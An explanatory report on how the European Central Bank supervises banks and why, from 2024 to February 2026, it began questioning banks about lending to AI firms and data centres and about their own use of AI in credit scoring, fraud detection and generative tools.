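# The European Central Bank's questions to banks about AI and data centre lending

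## How the ECB supervises banks and what counts as an exposure

The European Central Bank (ECB) is the central bank of the euro area and supervises the area's largest banks. In February 2026, news outlets reported that its supervisors were asking some of those banks for details of their lending to AI firms and to data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. The supervisors were also holding workshops on how banks use generative AI, which is AI that produces text, code or images. In November 2026, news outlets reported that the ECB was considering a fuller review of data centre loans, possibly with inspections. How much these steps can achieve depends on the ECB's powers over a bank and on what the bank counts as money at risk.

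### The banks and their supervisor

The ECB supervises banks through the Single Supervisory Mechanism, a joint system of the ECB and national authorities set up by *Council Regulation (EU) No 1024/2013* (Council of the European Union, 2013). According to the ECB's supervision website, every bank in the system is "less significant" by default, and the ECB supervises it directly only if it meets at least one of several criteria. The main criterion is total assets above €30 billion. A smaller bank also qualifies if its assets exceed 20% of its home country's GDP, unless they are below €5 billion. The ECB normally supervises the three most significant banks in each country whatever their size, and it can add banks with large cross-border business. National authorities supervise the rest, subject to ECB oversight, as described in the ECB's supervisory manual (2024).

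The number of significant banks changes slightly from year to year. The ECB's 2025 review covered 105, according to the press release on the Banque de France's website (2025), while PwC's *ECB publishes results of 2026 geopolitical risk reverse stress test* gives 110 for an exercise the following year. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, reports that significant banks hold nearly 82% of banking assets in the participating countries.

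Article 25 of the regulation requires the ECB to keep supervision apart from monetary policy, with separate staff and reporting lines, and neither task may determine the other. The separation is less complete at the top, because the Governing Council, which sets interest rates, can object to the Supervisory Board's draft decisions about banks.

The ECB also analyses financial stability, which is a separate activity. Its best-known publication in this area is the Financial Stability Review, a twice-yearly report on risks to the financial system as a whole. A warning in the Review, for example about the price of technology shares, does not oblige any individual bank to act. Authorities can address system-wide risk with other tools, mainly extra layers of capital called buffers. National authorities normally set these, and Article 5 lets the ECB impose higher ones but not lower ones.

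### From a question to an order

The supervisors' tools run from conversation to compulsion. They need not use them in that order, and several can run at once.

The mildest supervisory tool is a question or a workshop. Each significant bank has a Joint Supervisory Team, a group of ECB and national staff who follow it all year and can ask it questions directly. Supervisors can also invite several banks to a workshop to compare what they are doing. Both methods are quick and take little work, which suits a subject that supervisors are still learning about. However, banks may use their own definitions when they answer, so supervisors cannot add the answers up to a total.

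Under Article 10 of the 2013 SSM Regulation, the ECB may require all information necessary for its supervisory tasks, including at regular intervals and in a fixed format. Recipients cannot refuse on grounds of professional secrecy. The ECB must specify the information it wants and allow a reasonable time for the reply, under a further rule reproduced in Better Regulation's *Ad-hoc requests for information under Article 10 of the SSM Regulation* (2014).

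The ECB can require information from banks, their holding companies, people belonging to either, and outside firms to which they have outsourced functions or activities. A technology company that runs an AI service for a bank under an outsourcing arrangement can therefore receive a request. A data centre developer that has only borrowed from the bank cannot, and neither can an investment fund that lends to the developer. The ECB has to learn about such borrowers from the bank's own files, whose quality depends on what the bank asked its customer.

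In a targeted review, supervisors examine one subject at several banks from their desks and compare the results. *Effectiveness of supervisory activities in mitigating banks' commercial real estate risk*, a recent ECB working paper by Jo, Demartis and Palligkinis, describes one such review of loans on property such as offices and shops. It began in September 2021, when supervisors compared 32 banks to find outliers and gaps in the data. They then looked closely at 15 of those banks, chosen for large office or retail exposures, high risk indicators or doubtful data, and sent them recommendations and follow-up measures.

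In an on-site inspection, inspectors who are independent of the bank's regular supervisors notify the bank, request documents, interview staff, read files and write a report. The ECB then sends the chief executive a letter listing required or recommended actions, with any deadlines. Articles 11 and 12 of the regulation give inspectors the right to enter business premises, copy records and demand explanations, without prior announcement if the inspection requires it. For loans, they may review a sample of individual credit files. Mercier, Ripoll Sánchez and Kostribova (2026) report in *More risk-focused and effective on-site investigations* that national authorities supply most of the inspectors. They put the average time from kick-off to final report at 29 weeks in 2026, down from 33 in 2025, with 4 to 16 of those weeks typically spent on site.

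The property campaign allows a rough comparison of inspections and desk reviews. Supervisors inspected 22 banks between 2021 and 2022, and a separate 15 went through the targeted desk review. Jo and colleagues compared both groups with 44 other large banks, using the coverage ratio, which is provisions (money set aside for expected losses) divided by loans already in serious trouble. After an inspection, the ratio rose by about 12 to 14 percentage points relative to the comparison banks, and the difference lasted at least eight quarters. After the targeted desk review, the ratio improved at first, but the gain faded after two quarters, and the average effect over the whole period was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

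Supervisors chose the banks because of their risks, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the result. The rise in coverage is also relative to the comparison banks, where coverage was falling. Some of the increase may be provisions that inspectors told banks to make, rather than a sign that banks became more careful. Still, the contrast fits what the two exercises demanded. The inspections led to 297 measures, about 13 per bank, while the targeted review led to 76, about five per bank. Inspectors often found that collateral values were out of line with the market and that banks had not properly updated valuation reports, problems that are hard to detect off-site.

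All significant banks also go through the yearly Supervisory Review and Evaluation Process. Supervisors examine a bank's capital, liquidity, profitability, governance and risk management, and use the results to set a capital requirement for that bank on top of the minimum for all banks. For 2026 this additional requirement averages about 2.1% of risk-weighted assets, a measure that counts risky assets more heavily than safe ones (ECB, 2025). Overall requirements and guidance come to 15.6%, below the 20.2% total capital that banks held on average in mid-2025.

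Findings from the other tools can affect this number. In stress tests, for example, banks calculate their losses in an imagined recession. The annual report of the ECB (2026) explains that poor practice in a test can influence the binding requirement, while the size of the losses helps to set a further recommended cushion, called guidance. The review can also lead to a charge for a specific type of lending. Six banks have an add-on for leveraged finance, meaning loans to companies that already carry heavy debt. It averages 0.16 percentage points, or €160 million of capital on €100 billion of risk-weighted assets. A similar charge for AI lending would be legally possible, but the ECB (2026) announced in November that it was keeping capital requirements "broadly stable" for 2027.

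Under Article 16, the ECB can order a bank to hold more capital, set aside more for particular loans, cut back a risky business, withhold dividends or remove a member of its management. It can act before any loss or breach occurs if a supervisory review finds the bank's risk management and capital insufficient for its risks, or if it has evidence of a likely breach within twelve months. Fines for breaches of directly applicable EU law can reach 10% of annual turnover, or twice the profit gained or loss avoided. The bank normally has a right to be heard before a decision and can ask an internal review board to reconsider it, but the request does not by itself suspend the order.

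### A loan from the bank's side

Suppose a bank promises €100 million to a company that is building a data centre. The company borrows the money in stages as construction proceeds and has taken €60 million so far, which is the drawn amount. The committed exposure is the full €100 million, because the bank must lend the remaining €40 million on request as long as the company meets the conditions of the contract. A report that gives one of these figures without saying which can mislead readers. The committed figure is usually the better guide to the bank's risk, since a company that is running short of cash has a strong incentive to draw the rest.

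The bank then estimates the probability of default, the chance that the borrower fails to pay within a year. Say it is 2%. The bank also estimates how much it would lose after taking and selling the collateral, which here is the data centre itself. If the company has drawn the full €100 million and the sale brings in €60 million after costs, the loss is €40 million, or 40%. Multiplying the three numbers gives the expected loss for the year:

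2% × 40% × €100 million = €0.8 million

On the drawn €60 million alone, with the same percentages, the result would be €0.48 million. The 40% is the least certain of these inputs, because nobody can be sure what a half-finished or half-empty data centre would sell for, especially when other lenders are selling too.

For a healthy loan, the bank sets aside a provision equal to the loss it expects from a default in the next twelve months, which is about €0.8 million in this example. If the risk has increased significantly since the bank made the loan, accounting rules require the bank to move it to Stage 2, where the provision must cover expected losses over the loan's remaining life. If the yearly probability of default rises to 5% with four years left, the provision rises to roughly €7.4 million (ignoring interest), even though the company has not missed a payment. Supervisors therefore spend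 a lot of effort on how banks rate borrowers. According to the ECB, 13.6% of significant banks' loans to non-financial companies were in Stage 2 in the third quarter of 2025.

Capital absorbs losses the bank did not expect. It is mostly shareholders' money and, unlike a provision, is not set aside for any one loan. If the loan in the example counts in full and at its face value, the 15.6% figure implies €15.6 million of capital, though the actual rules count only part of any money promised but not yet drawn, and risk weights vary. A default would cost €40 million, far more than the provision and capital for that loan together, but the bank can cope because most of its other borrowers keep paying.

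That works only if borrowers fail independently of one another. Suppose a bank has 50 such loans, worth €5 billion in total. At a 2% annual default rate, it expects one default a year, costing €40 million, which its provisions cover. It holds €780 million of capital for these loans, so 21 borrowers would have to fail at the same time to use up both provisions and capital. That is close to impossible if the borrowers are in unrelated trades, but much less so if they all rely on demand for AI computing. A bank that estimates each loan's risk on its own will miss this added risk.

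### Direct and indirect exposure

An exposure is the amount a bank could lose if a borrower or other counterparty fails. A loan to a data centre company is a direct exposure because the company owes the bank money. The bank has the company's name in its records and can calculate the amount owed.

An indirect exposure is one that a bank has through another party. Suppose an investment fund has €400 million from its investors, borrows another €200 million from a bank, and lends the full €600 million to data centre developers. Lending by funds, rather than by banks or through public bond markets, is called private credit. If the developers fail, the fund may be unable to repay the bank. The investors lose first, so the bank is safe until losses pass €400 million, and in that respect it is better placed than a direct lender. But the bank's records list the borrower as a fund, so a search for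 loans to data centres would miss the €200 million.

Supervisors had begun to test similar links before they asked banks about AI. In 2025 the ECB asked selected banks to model how their exposures to trading counterparties would change under stress, partly to find weak points in their dealings with non-bank financial firms. After allowing for collateral, exposures to companies and non-bank financial firms based in the United States were particularly large. The exercise had no direct effect on capital requirements.

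## 2024 to January 2026: AI construction turns to borrowing and the ECB warns of a correction

In November 2024, when the ECB warned of a possible bubble in AI-related assets, technology companies were paying for most AI data centres out of their own profits. If AI had disappointed then, the losses would have fallen mainly on the companies' shareholders. During 2025 the companies began to borrow on a large scale, and more of the risk passed to lenders, including banks.

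### A warning about share prices

The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2024), published on 20 November 2024, warned of "the possibility of an AI-related asset price bubble". One reason for concern was that a handful of companies, mostly American, had come to account for a large part of the stock market's value and earnings. Reuters' *ECB warns of 'bubble' in AI stocks as funds deplete cash buffers* (2024) was less guarded and described a bubble that could burst abruptly.

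The evidence came from the stock market, where US share indices had reached record highs and the extra return investors could expect for holding shares instead of safe bonds was at a record low. Earnings reports from a company such as Nvidia, which designs AI chips, could move prices about as much as official economic data. The ECB expected trouble to reach the euro area largely through investment funds. If a fall in US technology shares led investors to withdraw their money, funds short of cash might have to sell other assets, including the bonds of euro area companies. The ECB also discussed credit risk in the same edition, but it was worried mainly about property companies, small businesses and poorer households.

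Banks are more exposed to a bubble that rests on loans than to one that rests on shares. A person who buys shares with savings and loses half the money has nobody to repay, but a lender that loses money may be unable to repay its own creditors. *All chips in!* (2025), by Bank of England staff, similarly says that the AI boom had mainly involved shares until 2025, so a fall in prices would not necessarily have had severe consequences for the financial system.

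Banks can still lose money on shares when investors borrow to bet on them. Archegos, an investment firm with large positions in technology companies, collapsed in March 2021 because it could not meet its banks' demands for cash. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2025) found no sign of similar hidden bets on AI companies, but its data covered only trades with at least one UK party.

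### From cash flow to debt

The biggest spenders on AI construction are hyperscalers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet, which operate cloud computing and data centres on a very large scale. Reuters' *Tech companies tap debt markets to fund AI and cloud expansion* put large technology companies' data centre spending for 2025 at $400 billion, nearly double the previous year's.

Even very profitable companies struggle to pay for that out of earnings. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026) examined the shift to borrowing for the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an international organisation that serves central banks. The paper covered Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, which had historically carried less debt than other US companies. By 2025 their free cash flow, the cash left over from operations after investment, was smaller than their investment.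 They could have sold new shares instead of borrowing, but AI share prices were volatile and a sale would have diluted existing owners. Debt let them spread the cost over the years in which a data centre earns money.

Nobody knows how many years that will be. By a common rule of thumb, the building accounts for only a quarter of the cost of a new data centre, and computers and other equipment for the rest. The Bank of England lists the useful life of AI chips among the main uncertainties. If newer chips make the old ones obsolete early, a lender's collateral may be worth little well before the loan falls due.

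Morgan Stanley has forecast that AI infrastructure will cost $2.9 trillion between 2025 and 2028. It expects about $1.5 trillion of this to come from outside the hyperscalers, including $800 billion from private credit. The forecast is widely cited, but Morgan Stanley earns fees from arranging this kind of financing.

### Corporate bonds

A bond is a loan split into pieces that investors can trade. Fortune (2026) reported that the five companies issued about $121 billion of bonds in 2025, compared with $40 billion in 2020. Much of the borrowing came in the autumn, when Oracle sold $18 billion in September, Meta $30 billion in October, and Alphabet $17.5 billion and Amazon $15 billion in November, according to The Standard's *Alphabets debt raise fuels forecasts for record year in corporate bond sales* (2026).

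Bank of America's $121 billion total includes $27 billion for a Meta data centre in Louisiana (Fortune, 2025), so adding that deal to the total would count it twice. A separate company, not Meta, issued that debt, which leaves about $94 billion in bonds issued by the five companies themselves.

A company that issues an ordinary bond owes the money whether or not its data centres earn anything. If demand for computing is lower than expected, its shareholders lose money first. Bondholders go unpaid only if the whole company cannot pay, which is very unlikely for Alphabet or Microsoft. Oracle has less spare cash, and investors grew more worried about its debt in 2025. According to the Bank of England, the yearly price of insuring $10 million of that debt against default rose from less than $40,000 at the end of July to around $120,000 in late November.

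Bondholders can also lose money without a default, because a bond's price falls when investors demand a higher yield. Murugaboopathy (2026) reported for Reuters that 78 of 91 hyperscaler bonds issued in 2026 had higher yields on 28 July than when they were sold. The median rise was about 0.22 percentage points, which would lower the price of a typical ten-year bond by a little under 2%. That loss is small, but many investors would share it, because Goldman Sachs expected the hyperscalers to issue roughly $250 billion of bonds in 2026.

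### Special purpose vehicles

A technology company can also keep the debt out of its own accounts by using a special purpose vehicle, a company that exists to own one project and borrow against it. The BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026) describes the usual arrangement. Several investors put equity into the vehicle, which borrows the rest from private credit funds and other institutions and builds or buys the data centre. The hyperscaler takes a minority stake and commits to renting the site or buying its computing capacity for years ahead, and the vehicle repays its lenders from the rent. This replaces a large initial cost for the hyperscaler with a yearly one. The BIS calls this "shadow borrowing" because a binding promise to pay rent is economically close to a debt.

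The Louisiana project, a campus called Hyperion, is one of the largest examples. Meta (2025) announced in October that funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital would own 80% of the venture and Meta 20%. The buildings and long-lived power, cooling and network equipment would cost about $27 billion to develop. Blue Owl raised part of the money by selling debt to the bond investor PIMCO and others. The Bank of England puts this debt at $27.3 billion.

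Meta's first lease lasts four years, with options to extend, which is short for a project of this size. To reassure investors, Meta gave a residual value guarantee for the first 16 years. If Meta leaves and the campus has lost value, Meta may have to pay the venture in cash, up to a cap. The announcement gives no figure for the cap.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that lenders are still owed $20 billion when Meta leaves, the campus would sell for $12 billion, and the guarantee pays at most $6 billion. The owners would lose their equity, Meta would pay $6 billion, and the lenders would lose $2 billion. If the cap were $8 billion or more, Meta would cover the lenders' entire shortfall. If Meta stays and pays its rent, the lenders are safe even if the computers sit idle, and Meta's shareholders bear the cost of weak demand.

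Fortune cited a Moody's estimate from early 2026 that the five companies had committed $662 billion to data centre leases that had not yet begun, and which do not yet appear as debt on their balance sheets. The BIS adds that banks provide funding lines to the vehicles, so a vehicle that struggles to refinance its debt could create difficulties for a bank that funds it.

### Private credit

Private credit funds buy the debt of these vehicles and also lend to AI companies directly. Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that the funds' outstanding loans to AI-related companies had grown from almost nothing to more than $200 billion, or nearly 8% of all private credit loans. They project that the total will reach $300 billion to $600 billion by 2030. The estimate counts loans to companies that the data provider PitchBook files under AI, big data or cloud technology, so it does not measure lending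 for data centres.

A private credit fund negotiates each loan directly with the borrower and usually keeps it until it is repaid. This makes it easier to tailor a loan to the risks of construction, such as a late connection to the power grid, but outsiders see little of the terms. The AI loans averaged $169 million, nearly twice the $90 million average for the funds' other loans. Their other terms were similar to those of the rest of the funds' loans. They ran for just under five years, fewer than half had collateral, and borrowers paid about 6 percentage points above a benchmark interest rate.

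The fund's investors bear the first losses, ahead of any bank that has lent to the fund. Most funds lock in their investors' money for about four to eight years, which reduces the risk of a sudden rush to withdraw. AI-related loans also made up only about 5% of the average fund's lending. But only about a fifth of funds lent to AI-related companies at all, so some of those must have had far more than 5% of their lending at stake, and the average understates the risk to a bank that lends to one of them.

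### Bank loans

Banks also lend directly to data centre projects, usually in groups because the sums are too large for one lender. In November 2025, about 20 banks were providing roughly $18 billion for an Oracle-linked campus in New Mexico, according to Bloomberg's *Banks Lend $18 Billion for Oracle-Tied Data Center in New Mexico* (2025). BNP Paribas was one of the four lead banks. A month earlier, The Edge Singapore carried a Bloomberg report on $38 billion of loans for two sites in Texas and Wisconsin, with portions going to BNP Paribas and Société Générale. The ECB directly supervises both French banks. The reports relied on unnamed people close to the deals and did not establish how much of the loans either bank would keep.

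Vantage Data Centers was developing the two sites for Oracle, which would use them to supply computing to the AI company OpenAI. Repayment therefore depends directly on Oracle and indirectly on OpenAI. Oracle would still owe rent if OpenAI needed less computing than planned, so the banks would be in trouble only if Oracle failed to pay.

In that case the project's owners would lose money first, but their share of the funding can be small. Capital Brief reported an earlier plan, for what appears to be the same Texas site, to fund a $25 billion campus with $22 billion of loans and $3 billion of equity. Under that plan, if the finished campus lost more than 12% of its value, it would be worth less than the loans.

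The banks may not hold the loans for long. In the New Mexico deal, the leading banks planned to sell the debt on to others. Once a bank sells its portion, the buyer bears any loss, but if market conditions worsen before the sale, the bank may be left with far more debt than it meant to keep. A bank's exposure can therefore change a great deal within a few months. Some loans also end up in collateralised loan obligations, which are pools of loans divided into slices and sold to investors. The Bank of England warned that this makes it hard to trace who would finally bear a loss. It estimated that new lending to AI companies by banks and other lenders tripled between 2023 and 2024, then rose again to almost $100 billion in 2025 by the time of its December report.

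### November 2025 and January 2026

The borrowing was well under way when the ECB published its next autumn review on 26 November 2025, but the ECB's first concern was still share prices. In the *Financial Stability Review, November 2025* (2025), the ECB's vice-president, Luis de Guindos, wrote that market sentiment could "shift abruptly", for instance if AI companies' earnings fell short of expectations. Shares in the seven dominant US technology companies had gained 58% since 8 April, compared with 24% for the rest of the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The five most valuable companies in the index made up around 30% of its value. In a Bank of America survey that month, 53% of fund managers said AI shares were in a bubble.

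The ECB was less sure that there was a bubble. It pointed out that, unlike many companies in the dot-com boom around 2000, the hyperscalers had high profits, varied businesses and little debt. It expected investment funds, insurers and other non-banks with large US holdings to bear most of the direct losses from a market fall.

The main change from 2024 was a short passage on credit. The ECB wrote that profits still paid for a large part of AI investment, but that bonds and private markets were playing a growing role, which added to the financial system's exposure if AI disappointed. This could still be consistent with the remark about hyperscalers' low debt, since the companies had started from a low level and some of the new debt belonged to other borrowers. The accompanying press release, the ECB's *Financial stability vulnerabilities remain elevated* (2025), highlighted tariff-vulnerable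 companies and banks' funding ties with non-banks among the main risks to banks, but not loans to data centres.

On 7 January 2026, the BIS published the bulletin by Aldasoro and colleagues, which focused on borrowing. They judged the risks to the economy and financial stability "moderate", largely because the boom was not especially big by historical standards. US spending on data centres and factories for computer equipment had reached about 1% of GDP by mid-2025. That was similar to the US shale oil boom of the 2010s and half the size of the rise in technology investment in the 1990s. Japan's commercial property boom in the 1980s was more than five times as large relative to the economy.

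In their figures, economic growth slowed by more than 1 percentage point on average after earlier investment booms ended. The sharpest slowdown followed the dot-com boom, one of the smaller ones, so a boom's size is an imperfect guide to how much growth slows afterwards. They also warned that debt outside companies' balance sheets could make the losses worse than in the past.

The bulletin also pointed out that shareholders were paying for exceptional future profits, while private credit funds charged AI companies about the same interest as other borrowers. Aldasoro and colleagues concluded that either lenders were underestimating the risk or shareholders were expecting too much. But part of the gap could arise without either mistake, because a lender gets no extra interest if a company does brilliantly. A business with a small chance of enormous profits can therefore have expensive shares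 and still be an average credit risk. The share prices and interest rates also come from different companies, since the typical private credit borrower is far smaller than Microsoft or Alphabet.

As debt funded more of the data centre construction, concern shifted from whether AI shares were overpriced to whether the borrowers could repay.

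## May to November 2025: the first workshops on how banks use AI

While technology companies were turning to debt in 2025, ECB supervisors were also studying how banks use AI in their own work. Between May and August, they held workshops with 13 significant banks on using AI for fraud detection and credit scoring, which estimates how likely a borrower is to repay. A faulty model for either task can cost a bank money even if the bank has never lent to an AI company.

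### The thirteen banks

AI was common in banking by then. Machado (2025), a member of the ECB's Supervisory Board, said in the speech *Time is on our side* that 88% of significant banks used it. *ECB supervisory priorities 2026-28*, an article by the consultancy Forvis Mazars, cites ECB figures that 30% of banks used AI for credit scoring and 62% for fraud detection in 2024.

Supervisors picked 13 banks, with headquarters in nine countries, from those that had reported using AI for credit scoring, fraud detection or both in a yearly data collection. Ten used it for credit scoring and ten for fraud detection, so seven must have used it for both. Each bank received questions in advance and then met the supervisors for three to four hours, in a fully or partly remote meeting. The supervisors sent no further questionnaires and did not follow up with individual banks. The results came out in November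 in an article by staff of the ECB and the Dutch and German central banks, *AI’s impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025), and in a set of slides, *AI workshops with banks 2025* (ECB, 2025).

Singh and colleagues warned against generalising from so few banks. This limit matters more for fraud detection than for credit scoring because, according to the slides, the ten credit scoring banks were about 67% of all significant banks that reported such systems in production, while the ten fraud detection banks were only about 26%. These shares imply totals of roughly 15 and 38 banks respectively. The percentages from Forvis Mazars imply about 33 and 68, possibly because they include systems that banks were still developing or testing.

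The choice of participants also left out any bank that had tried AI and dropped it, or had decided against it. The ECB published the banks' answers as anonymised, self-reported information that did "not constitute a supervisory assessment". Machado had told banks that supervisory dialogue would become more positive the more they shared their practices and showed that their innovations were sound. That encourages banks to be open, but also gives them a reason to describe their models favourably. Supervisors also have much less chance to check such claims in a workshop of a few hours than in an on-site inspection.

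### How a credit scoring model works

To build a credit scoring model, a bank starts with old loans whose outcomes it knows. Suppose it has 10,000 of them and 400 borrowers (4%) defaulted. A computer program searches for the yes-or-no question that best separates the borrowers who repaid from those who did not, such as whether the borrower had missed a payment on another debt in the previous year. Of the 1,000 borrowers who had, 200 defaulted (20%), compared with 200 of the other 9,000 (about 2.2%).

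The program then splits the groups again. It might divide the 9,000 into 2,000 people whose repayments would take more than a third of their income and 7,000 whose repayments would take less. In the first group 120 people defaulted (6%), and in the second 80 did (1.1%). The chain of questions is called a decision tree. A new applicant's score is the default rate of the group they fall into. The bank can use the score to approve the loan, refuse it or set the interest rate.

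A single small decision tree is easy to read but crude. Gradient boosting, a common improvement, adds up many small trees, each built to correct the errors left by the earlier ones. This usually improves the predictions, but nobody can follow hundreds of trees by eye.

According to Singh and colleagues, the participating banks mainly used tree-based models for both tasks, and used neural networks mainly for fraud. A neural network passes its inputs through layers of simple calculations. During training, a program adjusts the numbers in those calculations until the results match past cases. A loan officer could not interpret the individual numbers. Logistic regression, a much older and simpler statistical method, adds up weighted inputs. It was not yet clear whether EU law would class it as AI, so a count of banks that use AI for credit scoring depends partly on the definition.

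Many of the banks kept using their older scoring tools alongside the new models, at least at first. If the two give conflicting results for an applicant, the bank has a reason to look more closely.

### How a fraud model works

A fraud model learns in a similar way, from past payments that the bank has labelled as genuine or fraudulent. It scores each new payment within moments, using details such as the amount, the device and how far the payment departs from the customer's habits. If the score passes a threshold, the system alerts a human investigator. The banks also used AI to look for stolen identities, hijacked accounts and fraudulent loan applications.

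Because fraud is rare, false alarms can outnumber real catches. Suppose 500 of a million payments are fraudulent, and a model flags 400 of these along with 0.2% of the genuine payments. Investigators then receive about 2,400 alerts, of which about 2,000 are false. A model that catches as much fraud but flags only 0.1% of genuine payments would cut the false alarms to about 1,000.

The banks reported greater accuracy, smaller fraud losses and fewer false alarms. For credit scoring, they reported more accurate predictions and lower default rates. However, they struggled to put a financial value on these gains, a problem ECB inspectors had repeatedly found with banks' digital projects in general. The workshops are therefore better evidence that banks find these models useful than of how much money the models save. Banks also said that better credit scoring models let them lend more, but some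 of the extra loans may go bad only in the next recession.

### Why supervisors ask how a model reaches its result

A model with a good record can still be unsafe, because the record comes from past conditions. Suppose a bank trained its model on years when one industry was booming, and the model gives good scores to anyone who works in it. If the industry slumps, the model will overrate thousands of borrowers, and any provisions based on its scores will be too low. A bank that knows how much its model relies on the borrower's industry can correct for this before the losses arrive. Knowing what the model relies on also helps the bank notice factors the model should not use and tell rejected applicants the reason.

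Most of the banks used software that estimates how much each input contributed to a model's result. For an applicant with an estimated default risk of 14%, it might start from the average of 4%, add 9 percentage points for a missed payment and 3 for heavy debts, and subtract 2 for a long-held job. This breakdown summarises a calculation that may be far more complicated, and it does not show that any of these factors causes people to default.

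The ECB published counts of the banks' answers, some of which are in the table below.

| Answer | Credit scoring | Fraud detection |
|---|---|---|
| Developed the model in-house | 9 of 9 | 7 of 10 |
| Considers the model fully explainable | 6 of 9 | 8 of 11 |
| Staff manually review the AI's decisions | 1 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| AI supports decisions but does not make them | 4 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| Has not assessed its dependence on outside providers | 3 of 8 | 2 of 8 |

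Most totals are below ten, presumably because some banks did not answer. The explainability answers for fraud add up to 11, one more than the number of banks, so at least one is a mistake or a duplicate.

The banks did not agree on what "explainability" means, so the figures on it may be less reassuring than they look. Some banks could name the main factors behind a result but could not trace the detailed steps, which a bank might reasonably call either full or partial explanation. Two answers on fraud described the model as not explainable at all. Singh and colleagues reported that a few banks seemed to lack full transparency about how some of their models reached results. Until supervisors set a common definition, a bank that answers "fully" may understand its model no better than one that answers "partially".

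Banks also differed in what they counted as human oversight. The slides describe human involvement as central to the banks' processes, and every bank involved a person in fraud detection, even if only to handle complaints afterwards. For credit scoring, one bank reported no human involvement and three chose "other". Banks often automated decisions on small consumer loans, and some counted it as human oversight if an employee would explain a decision to a customer who asked. This explanation may help the customer, but it does not prevent a bad loan. Automation is easier to defend for small loans because one mistake costs little, although a flaw in the model would repeat the mistake across all of them.

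None of the banks let a model keep learning by itself once it was in use. A model that keeps learning can adapt to new kinds of fraud, but it may also drift in ways that nobody has tested, and it may change after an auditor has examined it. A fixed model gives the same score for the same inputs. But it goes out of date, so the banks monitored their models' performance, and some collected corrections from staff who acted on the results.

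### Outside providers, data and responsibility

The banks built most of the models themselves but often ran them on cloud companies' computers. Many also relied on outside data, software libraries or risk tools. If a cloud service fails, a bank may lose its fraud alerts while payments continue. Few banks had explicit fallback procedures for an AI failure, and, as the table shows, several had not assessed how much they depended on providers. Others had taken precautions such as setting up backup sites or choosing European suppliers. One approach combined an in-house model with models from separate outside companies so that work could continue if one failed.

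Data was another weak point. Only a few banks said they effectively applied their data management standards and had adapted them to AI. The ECB has pressed banks for years to improve how they collect and combine risk data, but their average score for this in its yearly review did not improve in 2025. The problem extends well beyond AI models. In its annual report, the ECB listed banks' ability to add up their exposures to private credit among the data issues it was following. A bank that cannot do this reliably will also struggle to work out how much it has at stake in data centres through the funds it lends to.

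Nine of the 13 banks managed AI risks entirely within their existing risk management, one had a separate unit for them, and three had some other arrangement. About half had introduced a policy or committee specifically for AI, and some had appointed a chief AI officer. The ECB thought it was too early to tell whether any of these arrangements worked. Singh and colleagues added that the risk managers and internal auditors who check the business teams' work might need to do more.

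Eight of the banks had assessed their systems against the AI Act, the EU's law on AI, and four more planned to. Most expected the law to treat fraud detection as low-risk. The ECB does not enforce the Act, so its interest in these models comes from the losses they could cause a bank.

### The turn to generative AI

No bank in the sample used generative AI for credit scoring or fraud detection. For credit scoring, the banks cited development time, cost and doubts about its trustworthiness, and they preferred models built for the purpose. Both tasks involve sorting cases by risk, and a large language model has no obvious advantage at this over a decision tree trained on the bank's own loans. According to the slides, some banks hosted language models privately or chose a European supplier for them, which suggests that some were using or preparing them for other work.

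In response, the ECB's *Supervisory priorities 2026-28* (2025), published in November, set out a "more targeted approach" to generative AI alongside continued monitoring of AI in general. The ECB planned mainly to hold another round of workshops with selected banks. It also intended to work with the European Banking Authority, an EU agency, and with the national authorities that enforce the AI Act. For cybersecurity, by contrast, it planned a campaign of on-site inspections. The ECB was still deciding how much generative AI mattered to the safety of banks, and it expected the workshops to help it prepare for later reviews.

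*Supervisory priorities 2026-28*, an ECB blog post (Donnery and Quagliariello, 2026), described the change in January 2026 as a move from "prudentially relevant applications to generative AI more broadly". Prudentially relevant applications, such as credit scoring, bear on a bank's financial soundness. A tool that summarises documents or answers customers' questions has a less direct effect, but many employees may rely on it, and the bank usually buys the underlying model from an outside company. The 2025 findings about in-house models with fixed behaviour are therefore a poor guide to such tools. By that autumn, 85% of supervised banks were using generative AI, according to the ECB's *Written overview for the exchange of views* (2026). The new workshops were under way by February 2026 (Taipei Times, 2026).

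The priorities for 2026-28 dealt with AI as a technology that banks use. They included a review of how carefully banks make new loans, which could in principle cover loans to AI companies, but they did not single out those companies or data centres.

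## February 2026: the ECB asks banks about lending to AI firms and data centres

On 23 February 2026, three months after the ECB published its supervisory priorities, Bloomberg reported that ECB supervisors were asking some banks about their loans to data centres. Insurance Journal reprinted the article.

### What Bloomberg reported

The ECB was asking "a small number of individual lenders" for more details of their lending to areas including data centres. Bloomberg did not name the other areas. The ECB was also running workshops on how banks use generative AI, and it asked about the benefits the technology might bring to individual banks.

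The article described a third set of questions, about banks' dependence on technology companies. The ECB and other authorities had asked about this before and had now widened their questions. They wanted to know what a bank would do if a cloud provider or data centre became unavailable at short notice. A bank that has never lent to a data centre can still be at risk if it relies on one as a supplier. In September 2025, for example, a fire at a state-run data centre in South Korea paralysed digital identity checks and loan services, according to Regulation Asia's *AI, Technology & Data*.

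Bloomberg's sources asked not to be named because the matter was not public. An ECB spokesperson declined to comment, and the ECB also declined to comment to the payments news site PYMNTS, according to its article *European Central Bank Gauges Lenders’ Risks From AI*. The evidence for the workshops is stronger than for the loan questions, because the ECB had announced the workshops itself in November 2025. The only source for the loan questions was Bloomberg's article, which other outlets repeated. The article's wording suggests that at least two of its sources were bankers, who would know what the ECB had asked their own bank but not necessarily what it had asked others.

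Neither Bloomberg nor the ECB published the banks' names, the questions or any deadline. It is unclear whether supervisors asked informally or used their legal power to demand information. If they asked informally, one bank might have reported only its loans to companies that run data centres, while another also included loans to cloud companies. If the ECB picked banks because they lend heavily to data centres, their average lending would poorly represent that of the roughly 110 banks it supervises. Supervisors could learn much about how these few banks assess and track such loans, but not how much all the banks had lent.

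At least one lender interpreted the ECB's attention as a signal to be cautious about lending to sectors such as data centres, according to one of Bloomberg's unnamed sources. PYMNTS's summary of the story referred to the ECB's "wish to signal" caution, but Bloomberg had not reported that the ECB intended this. The ECB would have to take a formal decision about a bank to order it to cut back its lending, and Bloomberg did not report any such decision.

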